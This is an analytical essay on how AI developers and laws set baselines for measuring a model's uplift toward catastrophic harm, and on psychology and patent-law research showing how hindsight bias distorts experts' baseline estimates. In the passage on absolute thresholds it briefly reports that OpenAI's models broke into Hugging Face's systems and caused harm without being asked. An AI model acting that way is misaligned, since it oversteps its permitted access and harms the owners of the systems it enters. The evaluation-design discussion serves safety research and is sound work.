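California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model).

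This baseline has no fixed date, but it leaves out AI. If a new textbook explains a difficult step, a chatbot that explains the same step creates no catastrophic risk under the definition. If a rival's chatbot explains the step instead, this exclusion doesn't apply. It's less clear whether the exclusion applies when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, because the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model.

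The exclusion also has the weakness of patent law's all-knowing skilled person, because it depends on whether the information is public, not on whether a novice would have found it. The phrase "substantially similar form" may reduce this weakness. When a model combines five scattered documents into one working plan, all the facts may be public, but no public source contains the plan, so a court could reasonably decide that the exclusion doesn't cover it. The exclusion applies to what a model tells people, not to what it does, so it gives a developer no defence if the model carries out a cyberattack by itself.

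An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a model covered by the bill. The ordinary-person standard was closer to a real uplift test, because a paper that only a specialist could find or understand might not count as such a source. But the exclusion was looser than SB 53's in another respect. The bill covered only very large and expensive models, so information from a smaller AI model could have counted as publicly available.

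New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without an exclusion for public information. Its test was whether the developer's model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm. That is a causal test, so it involves a baseline, but the legislators didn't specify one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

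The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes the risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, and OpenAI copies this language into its own document. The code gives no date or set of tools to compare against, and lets companies define their own risk tiers. It allows a company to do less testing on a model if relevant benchmarks show it is no more capable than an earlier model the company has fully assessed. This comparison with an earlier model leaves almost no room for capabilities to rise gradually under reduced testing.

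These laws therefore depend heavily on the thresholds that companies write for themselves. OpenAI's 2026 document is also its official framework under SB 53, so California law now requires the company to follow a document that includes the 2021 baseline. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is unclear. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise about "meaningful" help.

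### A fixed date or the latest model

Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021. Companies then release six models, each adding four percentage points. Each company's rule is to add safeguards if a model's uplift is at least five points.

| Release | Success with the model | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the tools of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
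| 2 | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 6 | 34% | 4 points | 24 points |

As in the earlier example of successive releases, no model breaks the rule when compared with its predecessor, but every model from the second onwards does when compared with the tools of 2021.

The case for the moving baseline is that safeguards on a model can prevent only the harm that the model adds. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking what additional risk a model creates "compared with the tools an actor already possesses". It compares an attacker's path to a harmful outcome to a ladder, with some rungs already in place and the model supplying others. A model that supplies a rung the attacker already has makes no difference. If anyone can use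 the fifth model without restriction, even perfect safeguards on the sixth would lower novices' success rate only from 34% to 30%, while researchers with harmless questions would still face all the restrictions.

This argument holds only if the fifth model will remain available. If its developer has published the weights, attackers can reach 30% whatever happens to the sixth model. But if the same company runs both models on its own servers, it can restrict or retire the fifth. Safeguards on all its models would then bring novices back to 10%, preventing 24 points of uplift rather than four. A company deciding on safeguards should include in the baseline only what would remain available whatever it decided.

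Rival companies make this harder. Suppose two companies each offer a model that raises attackers' success rate from 10% to 34%. If only one adds safeguards, attackers use the other model and the rate stays at 34%, but if both do, it falls to 10%. Each company can truthfully argue that adding safeguards alone would achieve nothing, even though adding them together would prevent all of the uplift. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

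OpenAI tries to deal with this by using different baselines for different decisions. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 to judge whether it is High, but may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

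It makes sense to separate the two decisions, because a competitor's release doesn't make OpenAI's model less capable. But the requirement to be more protective than the rival is easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards. And if OpenAI judged each relaxation separately, several small increases in risk could add up in the same way as the six releases. It would be safer to judge them all against the original level of protection.

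Anthropic has also moved towards taking competitors into account. It says its earlier policy promised to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever others did. It now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It therefore lists some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to adopt alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the company keeps minimum protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of its competitors, including filters on the model's answers, access controls and security measures.

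Uplift is also harder to detect against a moving baseline. A trial needs about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 14%, but only about 45 in each group for a rise from 10% to 34%. A company that compares each release only with the previous one will therefore tend to find no significant difference, even when the gains are real.

A fixed date is also hard to use as a baseline, because a company would have to recreate the tools of 2021 for a control group. It could rely on old results instead, but then it would credit the model with the effects of everything else that has changed. Suppose better textbooks have raised success without AI from 10% in 2021 to 14% today, and a new model raises it to 25%. The gain since 2021 is 15 points, but only 11 come from AI. The better comparison for total AI uplift is today's world without AI, which is roughly SB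 53's approach.

Even that comparison leaves out how skilled people are at using the model. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies confuse how much people get out of a model now with how much they would get after a few years of practice. A trial run in the week of release measures the first. If the company publishes the weights or keeps the model on sale for years, the second matters more.

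A fixed baseline also becomes less useful over time for telling models apart. Once every leading model is well above the tools of 2021, the threshold can show that AI has made a dangerous task easier, but not which new release deserves extra attention. A company can report both the total gain since a fixed date, to decide whether its models as a group need safeguards, and the gain over the previous model, to decide where to look for new dangers.

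### Judging the capability itself

Another option, which OpenAI uses for its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, is to drop the comparison and judge only what the model can do. As OpenAI explained before releasing Astra in September 2026, a model can meet this threshold by finding unknown security flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. It can also meet it by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition mentions a novice, a search engine or a date. Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have met the threshold.

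This spares evaluators the hardest part of the job, which is estimating what someone would have done without the model. They can give the model a set of protected systems and count how many it breaks into, without a control group or an expert's guess. Hindsight about the baseline can therefore distort the result much less. A series of small improvements can't go unnoticed either, because the required level stays the same when another company releases a better model.

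Absolute thresholds also suit models that do the work themselves. If a model can carry out an entire attack, the user's skill hardly matters, and comparing novices with and without the model mostly confirms that the model is capable. In biology, people still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, so a model's score alone is a less reliable guide to what people can do with it.

OpenAI still makes the comparison when it chooses which dangers to track, but doesn't repeat it for every model. It tracks a capability only if it could lead to harm that is "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. Its example of existing tools is those available in 2021. Not repeating the comparison saves work, but someone has to check from time to time whether the danger is still new.

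The main objection to an absolute limit is that safeguards achieve little on a model that gives attackers nothing new. Suppose a company sets the limit at 30% success on the dangerous task, and a rival has already published the weights of a model that reaches 34%. The company's new model also reaches 34%, so the rule requires safeguards, but attackers can use the rival's model instead. The result is correct evidence of a dangerous capability, but not that restricting this model is justified.

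That objection is strongest for widely available information and published weights. It is weaker when the rival could still add safeguards, or when its model is harder to obtain or use. It hardly applies to a model that causes harm without being asked. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the existence of other capable models did not reduce the damage. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model at its Critical level, and the reason for them doesn't depend on what attackers could get elsewhere.

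## Psychology experiments on hindsight bias

Unless a company runs a control group or judges a model's abilities directly, someone has to estimate what people would have done without the model. That person has usually seen the model's answer. Psychologists have spent fifty years measuring how much knowing an answer shifts such estimates.

### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the chances of four outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a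 sentence that named a different outcome as the true one, so three of those four groups had false information.

Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% among students who read no outcome. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, those who read an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

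This result alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the outcome of a war is evidence about the two armies, and people who learn it may reasonably change their minds about who was favoured. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. The stated outcome should have made no difference, but it still added 9.2 points on average. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a 2025 reflection on the original paper, Fischhoff traces the bias to people not realising how much an event has changed their view of the world.

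In a third experiment, Fischhoff asked students to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome. Those who had read of a Gurkha victory guessed that the others would give it a 42.6% chance, while those who had read no outcome guessed 24.5%. Across all the events, knowing the outcome added 8.7 points to these guesses. This experiment comes closest to an evaluator's job, because an expert who estimates a novice's baseline also has to work out how things look to someone who lacks information the expert has.

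In the first experiment, reading an outcome roughly doubled the odds participants gave it, on average. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task without a model and 25% succeed with it. If hindsight doubles an expert's estimate of the baseline odds from 1:9 to 2:9, the estimated success rate without the model rises to 18%. The uplift then appears to be 7 points instead of 15, and a company that adds safeguards when uplift reaches 10 points would not add them.

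Learning the outcome tended to raise the estimated odds most for unlikely outcomes. For one outcome of a near-riot in Atlanta, the estimated probability rose from 11% to 31%, which multiplied the odds by 3.5. This matters for uplift because a model helps most with tasks at which people would otherwise probably fail. Some of the pattern may be due to chance, because the groups had about 20 students each. If a group without outcome knowledge gave an unusually low estimate, the outcome would look both less likely and more affected by hindsight.

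The outcome that students read also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage on the Gurkha war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the warnings before Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In the second experiment, students believed they would have considered the same facts important without knowing the outcome.

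Fischhoff suggests that people who know an outcome may reason backwards from it, which hides the ways things could have gone differently. He compares this to solving a maze from the exit, where it is hard to see how someone starting at the entrance could get lost. An expert who checks a model's finished plan is in a similar position, because the plan doesn't show the mistakes a novice might have made.

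### Scientific results and replications

Researchers often hear that their findings were obvious and the study wasn't worth doing. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) tested whether hindsight could cause such complaints. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants read descriptions of experiments, and some also saw the results. Those who saw the results found them less surprising than the other participants expected to, and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment.

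These judgments resemble uplift evaluations more than judgments about wars do, because they concern whether a technical procedure would work. But a real result is good evidence about a repeat, so the people who saw it had some reason to be more confident, though their lower surprise is harder to justify.

Attempts to replicate both papers have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts at Fischhoff's study. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of people who didn't. The same team repeated the experiment on scientific results with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, according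 to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

The other two attempts to replicate Fischhoff's study failed. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered repeat of the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect size was only 0.12. The other attempt, by Pinto in 2024, combined the replication with a study of depressive symptoms.

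These failures don't overturn the literature, which contains hundreds of papers on many kinds of judgment, but they make the original 10.8 points a poor basis for a standard correction. In 2004, Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham in 1991 found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. These modest effects can still change decisions when an estimate is close to a threshold, but an evaluator can't subtract a fixed number of points from every expert's baseline.

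Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Participants read about four published studies, on topics such as whether early exposure to television delays language. Among the online workers, those who hadn't seen the results reported the most surprise on all four studies, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. The groups' predictions of whether the results would recur didn't differ significantly. The students also showed almost no effect.

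The design may explain this. Before giving their ratings, all the participants had to explain how the study could have come out differently, which is one of the better-supported ways to reduce hindsight bias. The people who hadn't seen the result had also explained why it might occur, which could have made it seem more likely to them. Without a group that skipped these steps, the experiments can't show how much the explanations affected the ratings.

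### Three forms of the bias

Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also titled *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three forms.

- **Memory distortion:** people misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen").
- **Inevitability:** people believe the event had to happen.
- **Foreseeability:** people believe that they could have predicted it ("I knew it would happen").

Fischhoff and Beyth demonstrated memory distortion using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, they asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Afterwards, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to events they believed had not. This distortion can only affect evaluators who made a forecast before seeing the model's answer, and they can avoid it by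 writing the forecast down.

The sense that an outcome was inevitable can bias an expert's estimate of what people would achieve without AI. An expert who has seen the solution may believe that anyone with a search engine was bound to reach it.

Foreseeability concerns what people think they themselves could have known, but these beliefs may also affect their estimates about novices. In Fischhoff's experiments, students' guesses about other people were close to the answers they gave for themselves. An expert who wrongly thinks "I would have found that in an hour" may estimate a novice's time by starting from that hour and adding a little for inexperience.

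Courts make similar judgments about other people's foresight. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed about 300 people. Bernstein argues in *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) that the court probably overestimated what the group should have known because it knew the outcome. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014.

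The three forms overlap, and Roese and Vohs call the evidence for separating them sparse. The distinction still helps in writing questions for experts, because "Was this bound to be found?" and "Would you have found it?" can lead to different errors. Neither question is about how many novices would have succeeded.

Knowing that an answer worked can also distort judgments of how good the answer is. Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguish this outcome bias from hindsight bias. People may think worse of a decision that turned out badly even when they know exactly how likely the bad result was. Bradon's thesis, *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs*, found that outcome information influenced ratings of experimental designs more than any other factor. An evaluator who knows that a model's plan succeeded may therefore overrate the plan as well as the baseline. These two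 errors push the estimated uplift in opposite directions.

### Surprise and explanation

According to Roese and Vohs, a surprising answer may protect an evaluator from hindsight bias, depending on whether they can explain it. If they find a coherent explanation, the surprise fades and the bias can be stronger than usual. If they don't, the bias may shrink or even reverse, so the outcome seems less predictable in hindsight than it did before.

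In 1991, Wasserman and colleagues repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments and told some readers that a sudden downpour in the dry season had decided a battle. Those readers showed no hindsight bias, presumably because the rain could have helped either side. Readers told that the winning troops' discipline had decided it showed as much bias as those told only who had won.

This is a problem for evaluators because language models usually explain their answers. An unusual step may surprise an expert at first, then seem obvious once they read a sentence on why it works. Munnich and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Wong in which people read about 12 studies of teaching methods. Some read the real results and others read the opposite, and explanations made both seem more obvious. Munnich and colleagues didn't consistently find this pattern in their own work. Students who received an explanation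 reported slightly more surprise than those who had seen neither the result nor the explanation.

The way information is presented also affects hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment on traffic accidents in which a computer animation more than doubled the bias compared with text and diagrams. They attribute this partly to the feeling of ease that clear information gives, which people mistake for a sign that the event was predictable. A well-organised chatbot answer might have the same effect, though the experiment didn't test this.

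Experts' interests may also affect their estimates. People tend to say that nobody could have foreseen a failure they were responsible for, but that they saw it coming if they were only observers. An expert who missed a step that the model got right may have reason to call the step difficult, while one who wants to appear knowledgeable may have reason to call it easy.

Hindsight can also distort judgments of when something became predictable. In a 2009 experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people gave repeated estimates as events unfolded and later tried to recall those estimates. They remembered the pattern of their rising confidence quite accurately, but placed each rise too early. The events lasted less than a minute, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how people remember years of scientific progress. Still, the result gives evaluators another reason to check when a document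 appeared instead of relying on an expert's memory that "everyone knew that by 2021".

### Experts, students and short passages

Most of the experiments described so far used students or online volunteers, who read short passages about unfamiliar events. The passages usually named the possible outcomes, and the participants seldom had anything at stake. An expert in an uplift evaluation already knows the field and may spend days on a technical task with no list of possible answers. The experiments show that knowing an outcome can distort judgment, but we can't use them to work out by how many points it distorts a biologist's estimate of what novices can do.

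The 1991 meta-analysis found less hindsight bias among experts in the task, but the 2004 meta-analysis, which included more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relationship between expertise and hindsight bias. Individual studies have found the bias in surgeons and other physicians.

Roese and Vohs think that whether expertise reduces hindsight bias depends on feedback. In a batting simulator, skilled baseball players showed less hindsight bias than novices when they recalled their predictions of where each ball would go. The players saw the result of every swing. Weather forecasters also get frequent, clear feedback on their predictions, while stockbrokers and political experts get less. Experts who judge uplift are more like stockbrokers, because usually nobody later tests how novices would have done without the model.

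### What reduces hindsight

The simplest remedy for hindsight bias is to warn people about it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a warning on 76 Stanford undergraduates, who listened to a 30-minute recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 to watch the bridge each winter and prevent a flood that would cause $1 million of damage. The precaution was worth taking if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

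One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. A second group heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In that group, 57.7% held the city liable, although the judge had told them to consider only what the city knew when it made its decision. A third group also heard the judge warn that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. In this third group, 56.0% held the city liable.

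The gap between the meeting and the trial is large, although some of it may reflect the setting, because a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame. The result is only weak evidence against the warning, because with about 25 people in each group, it is consistent with anything from a reduction of nearly 30 points to an increase of about 25. But Kamin and Rachlinski also cite several earlier studies in which warnings failed. Urging people to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers also failed.

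Asking people to write down reasons for other outcomes has worked better. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, clinicians read a patient's history and several possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease. Those who were told the correct diagnosis then estimated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Some of them were first asked to write a reason why each diagnosis might be right, which reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. This study is more relevant to evaluators than most because the participants were professionals working on a problem from their own field.

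Slovic and Fischhoff found something similar with scientific results. People who had seen a result showed less hindsight bias, though still some, when they had to explain how the experiment could have produced the opposite result.

Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that this is why their instruction failed. The judge asked people to imagine alternatives, but they didn't have to write anything, and some may not have done it. An evaluation form can avoid this by requiring the expert to write an answer before giving a number, such as two ways in which a capable novice with a search engine might have gone wrong.

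Listing too many alternatives can backfire. In 2002, Sanna and colleagues used the Gurkha war again and asked people to list either two or ten thoughts about an outcome that hadn't happened. Listing two thoughts made that outcome seem more likely, but listing ten made it seem less likely, apparently because people found it hard to think of ten and took this as a sign that the outcome was unlikely. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives.

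All these methods ask people to set aside something they already know. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a more radical proposal by Wexler and Schopp to split trials so that jurors would learn what happened only after deciding whether the defendant had been careless. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but saw enormous practical difficulties, since jurors can usually guess that something went wrong. The proposal follows the same principle as staged disclosure in patent cases. An evaluator has an advantage over a court, because an expert who receives a task without the model's answer can't tell from the task alone whether the model succeeded.

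Withholding one answer from an expert may not prevent hindsight bias if the expert has seen many others. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* follows up a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, in which people estimated values for objects and later tried to recall their estimates. The recalled estimates shifted towards the true values even when people had learned only the values of other objects in the same domain. People also made better estimates for new objects, so the bias seems to be a side effect of useful learning. Similarly, an expert who has read a model's answers to nine related tasks may overestimate how easy the tenth would have been. It would be safer to collect baseline estimates for all ten tasks before showing the expert any answers.

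### The curse of knowledge

Unlike hindsight bias, the curse of knowledge doesn't require anyone to reveal an outcome. A chemistry teacher may explain a reaction badly because they have forgotten what it was like not to understand it.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber introduced the term "curse of knowledge" in 1989. They first asked one group of people to predict companies' earnings from published financial reports. A second group saw the actual earnings and then tried to predict the first group's forecasts, with money at stake. The second group did best by ignoring the actual earnings, but their predictions were still biased towards those figures. When they traded assets whose value depended on the forecasts, the market reduced the bias by about half, and the less biased traders seem to have had more influence on prices. There is no such market to correct the bias of an expert who gives a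 model a single grade.

In 1999, Hinds tested the problem most relevant to uplift by asking experts, people with some experience and novices to predict how long a novice would take to complete an unfamiliar task, such as using features of a mobile phone. The experts predicted novices' times less accurately than people with some experience did, and tended to underestimate them. Methods meant to correct this, such as prompting people to recall their own difficulties as beginners, didn't help the experts much.

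If experts in biology make the same mistake, they will overestimate what novices can do without a model, though they may also misjudge what novices can do with one. Experiments on everyday tasks, such as using a phone, can't show how large either error is in biology. Virologists' forecasts of how novices would perform in a laboratory are a closer test.

Hinds's results suggest asking people who learned the skill recently, as well as leading specialists. A specialist could check whether a model's advice is right. A second-year student may not be able to judge advanced advice, but is more likely to remember which instructions made no sense to a beginner, and so could estimate how far a novice would get.

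The curse of knowledge also limits staged disclosure, because an experienced virologist may solve the task immediately and then be in much the same position as someone who has read the answer. To measure this effect, an evaluator could ask experts whether they solved the task before estimating the baseline, and compare the estimates of those who did with the estimates of those who did not.

### Language models as graders

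Developers also use language models to grade answers, and a model could estimate a novice's baseline too. If the model's prompt contains the solution, its estimate may show the same hindsight bias. This is easier to test in a model than in a human expert, who can't forget the solution between attempts. A developer can ask the same model again in a new session without the solution and compare the two estimates.

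But a new session doesn't remove what the model learned in training. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), Sarkar and Vafa asked models to identify business risks from old records of companies' calls with investors, and to predict election winners from candidates' biographies. They found signs that the models were using knowledge of later events. A grader that has to estimate what novices could do in 2021 faces the same problem, although these experiments tested forecasting rather than grading. Telling the grader to ignore everything after 2021 resembles the judge's instruction in the Duluth trial. A model trained only on older material would be better, if it is capable enough to understand the task.

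## Tests of hindsight bias in patent decisions

Some experiments on patent decisions are closer to an uplift evaluation than those about wars and floods. Participants read about a technical problem and judge whether an ordinary practitioner would have found the solution obvious, but only some of them know the solution.

### Mandel's experiments

Mandel (2006) reported the first experiment of this kind in *Patently Non-Obvious*. According to Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, Mandel used two simple inventions from real lawsuits. One was a baseball marked with the finger positions for different pitches, so that players could learn them without one-on-one coaching. The other was a fishing lure made of plastic with salt mixed in, so that it tasted salty.

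Law students acting as jurors read roughly a page on the existing products and the problem the inventor was trying to solve, then said whether a person of ordinary skill would have found a solution obvious. Other students read the same page plus a sentence that revealed the invention. The share who thought a solution to the baseball problem was obvious was 24% without that sentence and 76% with it. For the lure, the share rose from 23% to 59%, although Mandel later gave the second figure as 54% in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016).

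Mandel says the effect is larger in patent decisions than in other legal judgments. He lists four other experiments, on matters such as negligence and punitive damages, in which knowing the outcome changed the decisions of 24% to 34% of participants. The baseball result is well outside that range, but the lure result is close to the top of it.

Some participants also received a warning modelled on real jury instructions, which made no significant difference. In a two-part blog post on the study, *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?*, Zura (2006) adds that people who knew the invention and called it obvious were more confident than people who hadn't seen it. According to Zura, Mandel also concluded that judges are as prone to the bias as jurors, and patent examiners only slightly less. Those conclusions presumably rest on other research, since the participants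 in Mandel's experiments were mock jurors.

In *KSR*, the car pedal case, the U.S. Supreme Court was then considering the Federal Circuit's rule that a combination is obvious only if something would have prompted a practitioner to make it. *Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel, 2007) tested whether explaining this rule to mock jurors changed their decisions. The earlier documents explicitly suggested combining the existing ideas in one version of the scenario but not in another. *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006), another of Zura's posts, gives the results.

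| Scenario | Called obvious without seeing the invention | Called obvious after seeing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball, 2006 study | 24% | 76% | 52 points |
| Fishing lure, 2006 study | 23% | 59% (or 54%) | 36 (or 31) points |
| No suggestion to combine, 2007 study | 42% | 71% | 29 points |
| Explicit suggestion to combine, 2007 study | 49% | 85% | 36 points |

Mock jurors who knew the invention decided much the same way whether or not they had heard the Federal Circuit's rule. Instructions based on the *Graham* inquiries had no significant effect either. The rule did not make jurors too generous to inventors, as its critics feared, or protect jurors from hindsight, as its supporters hoped. Mandel still wanted to keep it because it might help with complex technology, which he hadn't tested.

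A trial judge who called a combination obvious without identifying a reason for it risked reversal by the Federal Circuit. Mandel's participants were told about this requirement, but they were answering a questionnaire, and no court would review their answers.

The explicit suggestion raised the share who called the solution obvious by 7 percentage points among people who hadn't seen the invention and by 14 among people who had. The difference may be due to chance, but it fits Fischhoff's finding that facts seem more relevant to people who know the outcome. An expert who has read a model's answer may likewise see a clear hint in a document where a novice would notice nothing.

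Even without hindsight, groups who had read the same page differed by more than ten percentage points in how often they called the baseball solution obvious. In the 2006 study, 24% of people who hadn't seen the solution called it obvious. When Mandel pooled those results with an identical study's, the share was 34%, so it must have been above 34% in the other study.

### Splitting the trial

Mandel's preferred remedy, which Zura quotes at length, was to split the decision in two, so that jurors decide whether any solution to the problem would have been obvious before they learn about the invention. In hearings without the jury, the court would determine the relevant prior art and the problem the inventor was working on. At the trial, the lawyers and experts would describe the prior art, the problem and what ordinary practitioners knew, but nobody could mention the invention.

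If the jury says no, the inventor wins on this point, because the inventor's solution can't have been obvious if no solution was. If the jury says yes, it learns what the invention was, writes down reasons why that solution might not have been obvious, and then decides whether it was. Hindsight can affect this later decision, but only if the jury has already found some solution obvious.

A judge sitting without a jury can't use this method, because the judge already knows the invention. Mandel also proposed splitting the decision at the Patent Office, which would presumably mean that someone assesses the problem before reading the applicant's solution.

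Mandel calls a split trial the only known way to eliminate hindsight from patent decisions. His experiments show that people who haven't seen the invention answer differently, but not that they answer correctly. Jurors could also guess that somebody had solved the problem, since otherwise there would be no patent to argue about. And, as with staged disclosure, the wording of the problem can reveal the solution.

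### Bias or learning

Lunney and Johnson doubt that Mandel measured a bias, because he didn't ask everyone the same question. People who hadn't seen the invention judged whether *a* solution was obvious, while people who had seen it judged whether *this* solution was. That difference could have widened the gap between the groups, even though logically it should have narrowed it, since if the marked baseball was obvious, at least one solution was. Someone who can't think of any solution may well say that none is obvious, whereas someone who has just read one only has to find it simple.

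They also object that a page of background gives very little information. In a real trial, the inventor's lawyers describe the long hours and failed attempts, and the other side shows how earlier work led almost inevitably to the invention. Mandel's participants had neither account, so the solution may have been their best clue to how hard the problem was. The jury in the real baseball case saw the marked ball and still did not find that it had been proven obvious.

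Lunney and Johnson mainly object that a difference between two groups shows bias only if we know which group is closer to the truth. In the real lawsuits, two judges thought each patent obvious and two did not. They take this split as a sign that the cases were close, and infer that the people with hindsight were probably nearer the right answer. They admit that court decisions are an unsatisfactory standard. All those judges had seen the inventions too, so their decisions can't show what people would have thought without hindsight.

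Learning that somebody solved a problem is also real evidence about how hard it was. Suppose half of all problems in a field are easy, meaning that 80% of practitioners would solve them, and half are hard, meaning that 20% would. Someone who knows nothing else should expect a practitioner to solve a given problem 50% of the time. If they then learn that one practitioner tried it and succeeded, they should change their estimate:

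chance that the problem is easy = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

chance that another practitioner solves it = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The estimate rises by 18 points without any bias. But if 50 practitioners tried and we learn only that at least one succeeded, the estimate should hardly change, because at least one of 50 people would almost certainly solve even a hard problem. We can't tell from a patent how many people failed before or besides the one who succeeded.

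In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) distinguishes judging one's own earlier beliefs in hindsight from judging another person's, and argues that it can be rational to use the outcome when judging someone else. After a flood, for example, a juror might reasonably suspect that the city's engineers had seen warning signs that nobody mentioned in court.

### The toothbrush test

Lunney and Johnson ran an experiment in which students read about ordinary toothbrushes, floss and ultrasonic toothbrushes. The problem was to design a cheap toothbrush that cleaned as well as floss between the teeth and as well as an ultrasonic brush behind them. Of the students who hadn't seen a solution, 48% thought one would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who read a description of the real invention.

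Another group learned that somebody had solved the problem and read four possible designs, without being told which was the real one. In that group, 38% called the real design obvious, which is not significantly different from the 48% in the group that had seen no solution. The last group got the same information, but first had to write down how they would solve the problem. In that group, 58% called the real design obvious.

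Lunney and Johnson suggest that people without technical training overestimate how hard technical problems are. Writing down their own ideas made students think more like practitioners, and their answers then resembled those of students who had simply seen the invention. If so, hindsight makes up for jurors' lack of skill rather than distorting their decisions.

The evidence for this is thin. The 58% figure is about as close to the 48% without hindsight as to the 70% with it. The last two groups had 50 students each, and if the others were about the same size, either difference could easily be due to chance. Students in the writing group also knew that a solution existed and saw the real design before judging it, so their answers weren't free of hindsight. Thirteen of them couldn't suggest any solution or left the space blank, yet seven of those thirteen called the real design obvious. A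 trained toothbrush designer might have thought of it, but these students had little basis for saying so.

The order of the designs may also have mattered. In the group that didn't write anything, 90% called the first design on the list obvious, compared with 6% for the last. In the writing group, the figures were 56% and 48%. Lunney and Johnson suspect that people who know there is an answer tend to seize on the first one they see, but they presented the designs in a fixed order, so the first may have been the most obvious.

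### How far the objection goes

Lunney and Johnson are right that Mandel's figures don't measure the size of a bias. Yes-or-no answers make the size even harder to judge, because a small change of opinion can reverse many verdicts. If "obvious" means a practitioner would have more than a 50% chance of finding the solution, and most people put that chance just under 50%, then a rise of a few percentage points in everyone's estimate could turn a large majority against the patent.

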